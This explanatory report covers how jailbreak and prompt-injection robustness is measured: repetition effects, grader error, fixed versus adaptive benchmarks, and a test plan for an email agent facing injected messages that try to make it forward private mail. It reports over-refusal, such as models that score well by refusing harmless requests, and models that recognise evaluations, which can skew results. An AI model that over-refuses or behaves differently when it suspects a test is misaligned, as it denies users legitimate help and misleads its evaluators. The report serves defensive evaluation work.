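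To test the effect of repetition alone, the team asked a small Llama model unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, with settings that made its answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, with about 50 tries each. The gap between the two figures isn't reliable because they come from different graders. Still, much of a sophisticated attack's apparent strength could come from repetition. Some of the 83% could also be grading error. When Nguyen and colleagues asked another set of requests 100 times each, phrase matching counted at least one success for every request, while an informal human check found one for about 42%.

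The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack with a single try per request succeeded 32% of the time, and a rival with up to 25 tries succeeded 64% of the time. In a second test, where each had at most five tries, the first attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rival 16%. The rival also lost most of its separate starting points in the second test, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

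Requests and policies also differ between papers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that some asked for harmless information, such as how adult websites charge their subscribers. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the other nine may get a high attack success rate without doing anything seriously wrong.

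A bare model and a product with filters can also give very different results. A model's name may not identify the exact version tested. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A sound comparison requires testing both systems at the same time, with the same requests, number of tries and rule for success, and using a grader whose errors are known for each system.

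### Refusing everything

A model can get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A model that refuses all 100,000 scores 100% on the harmful requests, but it also refuses 99,900 legitimate ones. A model that refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones scores 98% and refuses only 999 legitimate requests.

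Niloy and Rahaman found that adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered the attack success rate, as scored with the faulty phrase rule, by 40 percentage points on both models they tried, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. But they didn't measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests, so the models may have become more cautious about everything. They tested three other defences on harmless requests, but used only ten requests, which is too few to rule out a substantial rate of wrongful refusals.

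OpenAI found that, on difficult conversations, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary warnings. This is good evidence that this improvement didn't come from refusing more. The system card's jailbreak sections describe no similar check for harmless requests that resemble attacks, so the evidence against that explanation is weaker for the jailbreak scores.

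### Models that recognise a test

Even a correctly graded test can give a misleading result if the model recognises it as a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than its predecessor. OpenAI had already listed the problem as a limitation of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Forkast, the outside testing group Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

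These findings show that models often recognise tests, but not how much this changes their robustness scores. Suppose a model fails on 5% of the attacks it believes are real and on none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the test attacks, its measured failure rate will be 3%. A test could instead overstate the failure rate if a model took more risks because it believed nothing real was at stake.

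Tests based on ordinary work may give a model less reason to suspect it is being evaluated. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result supports OpenAI's finding that Astra is better aligned, but it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks and prompt injection because few ordinary coding tasks involve a determined attacker.

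## How to choose tests that keep telling models apart

Suppose a company builds an email agent on a GPT model that can read a user's inbox, search old messages, and draft and send replies. The company hides 500 known prompt injections in test emails and runs each one once. The agent resists them all. The company must then decide whether to let the agent send mail without asking the user first.

General guides to AI testing cover only part of this problem. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI bodies, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The guide covers only automated benchmarks, which CAISI acknowledges can't meet every evaluation objective. Its advice to define the objective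 before choosing a benchmark is still useful here.

### What the perfect score shows

The company can say that one version of the agent, with specific settings, resisted 500 known attacks on a given date. If the attacks are independent, the confidence limit explained earlier puts the failure rate on further attacks from the same source below about 0.6%. If the set is 50 attacks reworded ten times each, the effective sample size is closer to 50 and the limit is nearly 6%.

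The company can't say that the agent resists prompt injection in general, or that it is as robust as another agent with the same score. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and replaying 500 old emails doesn't meet that standard.

### Start from the decision

The company first needs a threat model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, recommends stating what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attackers are, and which weaknesses and intentions are in scope.

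For the email agent, the attacker is anyone who can send a user a message and wants the agent to forward private mail to an outside address. The attacker can't see how a stranger's agent reacts, but can buy an account and practise on it. The company allows 200 practice tries per scenario, because most of the searches run by Nasr and colleagues stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The company's test leaves out attackers who have stolen a password.

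Some things the company would like to know can't be tested, such as how many criminals will try to attack the agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends mapping what can and can't be measured. If the company writes down what its tests can't measure, a manager is less likely to assume that a good score covers those gaps.

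The decision concerns the whole product, so the main test should include its filters, tools and permissions. OpenAI's published score for the underlying model is a poor substitute. In an open competition run by Jain and colleagues, every team used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, but wrote its own prompts and code around it, and attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the teams' defences. The company should also run a smaller test with the outer filters off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, to see what happens if an attack gets past them.

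### The case for fixed, public benchmarks

The three stated aims of *JailbreakBench* are reproducibility, extensibility and accessibility. It was a response to many researchers keeping their attack prompts or code private, or testing commercial models that later changed, so that nobody could repeat their results.

The benchmark makes results reproducible by archiving each attack's prompts, the model's answers and the grader's verdicts. It also fixes the settings and uses a grader with public weights, so the grader can't change without notice. Researchers can extend the benchmark with new models, new defences and any kind of jailbreak attack, including adaptive ones. The tests are accessible because they are cheap and run on cloud services, so a research group doesn't need its own GPUs.

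The team also answers the objection that publishing jailbreaks helps criminals. Most attack code was already public, and most of the information sought in the test requests could be found with a search engine. The team expects developers to use the archive to train safer models.

A fixed set of prompts is valuable for research because two groups that disagree about a defence can both run it and find out why. It is also the best way to catch regressions, which are updates that reopen an old weakness. If an email agent resisted all 500 injections last month and fails on six of them today, the change didn't come from the attacks.

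A benchmark can be public without having a fixed set of attacks, though people often argue about the two choices together. *JailbreakBench* is public and accepts new attacks. It also states that properly testing a defence requires attacks tailored to that defence, so its position is closer to that of the critics of static tests than the debate suggests.

### The case for adaptive and private tests

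Maple and colleagues keep their attacks private so that developers can't train on them. They also object to public graders, because developers can tune a model to score well on them. Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which draws on the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep adapting.

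Evidence that keeping a benchmark private makes it last longer is mixed. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rated how well 26 benchmarks are protected against going out of date, on a scale from 0 to 100. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52 and the public version 9. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, scored 75, and none of the other 23 scored above 28. But these scores are expert judgements about precautions, not measurements of how long the benchmarks stayed useful, and at least one of the researchers also worked on AILuminate.

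Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, and most tested ability, so this is weak evidence about robustness tests. Keeping a test private stops developers from training on its exact items, but models can still learn to resist the same kind of attack from other sources.

Adaptive and private tests also have real costs:

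- **Expense.** An attacker with 200 tries in each of 100 scenarios could need 20,000 runs of the email agent, 40 times as many as the fixed test. Testing by skilled people costs even more.
- **Variance.** A search program may succeed one day and fail the next. Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of scenarios against one agent and 20% against another. With a separate set of 100 scenarios for each, a standard significance test would miss the difference about half the time.
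- **Secrecy.** As with Gray Swan's benchmarks, outsiders can't check the items or the grading. McGregor and colleagues accept that hiding test items can slow research, and recommend it only for benchmarks meant to guide real decisions.
- **Weaker comparison over time.** When the attacker improves between two tests, a change in the score may come from the attacker or the model.

Independent auditors can check results even when the test prompts are secret. Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules and their grader's error rates, withhold the prompts, and let authorised reviewers inspect the full records. They also withhold each model's results for individual kinds of harm, because they can't yet give reliable margins of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has also chosen private data for a new testing programme. It will start with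 models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### A set of tests for the email agent

A fixed test and an adaptive test answer different questions, so the company needs both. It could plan the following:

| Test | Question | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | Has an update reopened an old weakness? | The same 500 after every change |
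| Familiar attacker, used in developing the agent | Did the protective work succeed? | 100 new scenarios, up to 200 tries each |
| Held-out attacker | Does the protection extend to other attackers? | The same 100 scenarios and tries |
| Two experienced people | What did the programs miss? | Three days, with full details of the defences |
| Ordinary work | Can the agent still do its job? | 300 tasks |

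The held-out attacker matters most, for the same reason as in OpenAI's own tests, and using more than one is better. In the main contests run by Jain and colleagues, the most productive single attacker found 15 distinct successful inputs against Claude Opus 4.6, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53, respectively. Some of that gain came from extra effort, because the three together had three times as many contests as a single attacker.

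Human testers can try attacks that automated attackers miss. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model may refuse to try some strategies because of its own safety training. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers details of every defence, and researchers to attack their own defences by hand.

The company should report the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 200 tries as a curve. The result after one try shows how well the agent withstands a careless spammer, and the result after 200 shows how well it withstands someone who has practised attacks using their own account. Readers couldn't tell from a single figure which of these attackers the agent can withstand.

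The company should keep the new scenarios private and replace some of them, perhaps 30 of the 100, at each major version. The best fresh attacks for the fixed set are ones that have beaten a strong model, because they often work on weaker models too, as the replay of Gray Swan's contest attacks showed. Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replayed successful inputs. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while inputs that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

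Before running these tests, the email company has to check the grader. *JailbreakBench* compared six graders on 300 answers that three experts had labelled. It chose an open Llama model that agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did. But that grader wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers, which is far too many for testing a strong model. The company's task is easier, because a program can check whether the agent sent private mail to the attacker's address. People should still read every attack counted as a success and a sample of those counted as failures.

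The ordinary tasks reveal whether an agent resists attacks only by doing nothing. *JailbreakBench* pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%, so part of Llama-2's apparent safety came from refusing too much. The email tasks should include difficult cases, such as a legitimate message asking the user to forward an invoice to the accounts department.

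Finally, the company should decide in advance when to retire each test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write retirement rules when they create a benchmark. For example, the company might stop using a test to compare versions once two successive versions score above 99%, though the test can still catch regressions. Setting the rule in advance makit harder to drop a test because of an embarrassing result, or to keep one because its scores look good.

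### Signs that a test is stale

The clearest sign that a test is too weak to tell models apart is that scores cluster at the best possible value, as they did on OpenAI's Connectors test from GPT-5.5 on. Real robustness can produce the same pattern, so the evaluator needs other checks.

One check is to run several models against a small set of new attacks and see whether the old test predicts the results. The table gives attack success rates that *JailbreakBench* published in 2024 for models of that time. They show how badly a test can fail this check.

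| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular published prompt | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An attacker model that revises its prompts | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| A search program with a prepared starting prompt | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

A test using only the published prompt would have given three of the models perfect scores, but the search program jailbroke all three on most requests. *JailbreakBench* suggests that OpenAI had probably blocked the published prompt because it was so well known.

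Some disagreement between rankings is normal, however. In an earlier version of their study, Jain and colleagues measured how consistently their 21 scenarios ranked three models and got 0.21, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Each scenario had only a few contests, so chance could account for much of the disagreement. An evaluator should therefore compare rankings over whole tests rather than single scenarios.

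The two remaining signs of staleness are attacks that are older than the model and an attacker that was used in the model's training. Either one is a reason to try a new attacker before relying on the score, though the test can still be useful. The email company's 500 injections show at least two signs of staleness, because they are older than the agent and the agent's score on them is at the limit.

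### Which fixes last

Adding more items of the same kind only postpones saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, but their index takes test size into account, so part of that relationship follows from the formula. A larger test does measure more precisely. A perfect score on 5,000 old injections instead of 500 would lower the upper limit on the email agent's failure rate from 0.6% to 0.06%, but the test still would not measure how the agent handles a new attacker.

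Automation can keep a public benchmark more current by shortening the delay between a new attack and its use in testing. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreak papers into working tests and ran them all on ten models with the same grader. On average, the reproduced success rates were within 0.26 percentage points of the published ones, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average. But developers can also read the papers these attacks come from.

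Stronger attackers and larger budgets address the cause of saturation because they can find failures the old test missed, as they did with Gemini 4 Argon.

New scenarios help tell models apart when they test a different kind of weakness. In a follow-up by Jain and colleagues, the same attacker made 60 attempts against each of three models in each scenario. When the goal was to extract a previous user's secret, it succeeded 38 times against Claude Opus 4.6, 14 times against GPT-5.4 and 12 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the goal was to get a paper accepted with a forged review score, it succeeded 0, 1 and 47 times against the same models, in that order. Anyone who chose the safest model from just one of these scenarios would pick the model that did worst in the other. The team had picked the scenarios because earlier results differed so much, so gaps this large aren't typical.

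If models keep improving, they will eventually score near the maximum on even a much better test. Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024 to collect new attacks, and its indirect-injection benchmark is already on version 2.0.

### Comparing scores across versions of a test

Replacing scenarios makes results from different versions of a test hard to compare. Suppose attacks succeeded against the old email agent in 15% of scenarios on the first version of the test, and against its successor in 20% on the second version. The increase could mean that the new agent is weaker or that the new test is harder.

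The simplest solution is to run the old agent on the new test. If attacks succeed against the old agent in 40% of scenarios, the successor is clearly better. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar practice for dangerous abilities, in which evaluators compare a new model with one that a developer has already judged safe enough to release. But the company has to keep the old agent available, and OpenAI may change or withdraw the model behind it.

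If the old agent is gone, the company can use anchor items, which are scenarios that appear unchanged in both versions. A simple statistical model assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − r

where p is the chance that an attack succeeds within the budget, a is how easy the scenario is to attack, and r is how resistant the agent is. Results on the shared scenarios show how much r has changed.

Suppose attacks succeeded in 20% of the shared scenarios against the old agent and 10% against the new one. The odds of success were 1/4 against the old agent and 1/9 against the new one, so they were 2.25 times as high against the old agent. If attacks succeed in 20% of the new scenarios against the new agent, the odds there are 0.25. Multiplying by 2.25 gives estimated odds of 0.5625, or a success rate of 36%, for the old agent on the new scenarios, which it never faced.

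In its report AI 800-3, NIST uses a more general family of such models to estimate how difficult test items are, based on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In robustness tests, the estimate will exaggerate the new agent's progress if its developers trained on the shared scenarios. Shared scenarios that no attack can break are useless as anchors because both agents get the same result on them, so the company has to start linking the two tests before the old one is saturated.

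The evaluator also has to keep the same attacker or run both the old and new attackers for at least one version. Franco's audit of Claude Fable 5.1 lacked this overlap.

Linked scores still only show how models compare with each other. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that comparing a model with its predecessor can show that it improved but not that it is secure. To judge whether it is secure, the company needs an absolute standard, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard or a limit of its own.

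### Three results and three decisions

The email company sets its limits before testing. It will allow automatic sending only if the held-out attacker succeeds in no more than 2 of the 100 scenarios within 200 tries and the agent completes at least 90% of ordinary tasks. The table shows three possible results, and in all of them the agent again passes the 500 fixed injections and the familiar attacker never succeeds.

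| Result | Scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 200 tries by the held-out attacker | Ordinary tasks completed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1 | 94% | Allow automatic sending, starting with a small group |
| B | 1, 8, 31 | 94% | Require the user's approval for every message |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 61% | Don't deploy this version |

In result A, an attacker the company had never trained against broke one of 100 scenarios within 200 tries. The 95% upper limit for similar scenarios is about 4.7%, so a gradual launch with close monitoring is sensible. If the two human testers find a reliable attack that the programs missed, the company should fix the weakness and test again before launch, regardless of the results in the table.

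Result B shows why the attacker's budget matters. The agent would have met the limit if the attacker had only one try, but an attacker who practises could break almost a third of the scenarios. The agent may still be useful for reading and drafting if a person approves each message, though busy users may approve without looking. A firmer fix is ordinary program code that blocks mail to any address the user hasn't approved. The company would then have to repeat the test with an attacker who knows about the block and may look for another way to get the data out.

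The agent in Result C has the best security score but is the least useful. Its filters probably block legitimate messages along with malicious ones. If the company loosens them, it has to run the adaptive tests again, because the perfect score came from a version it won't release.
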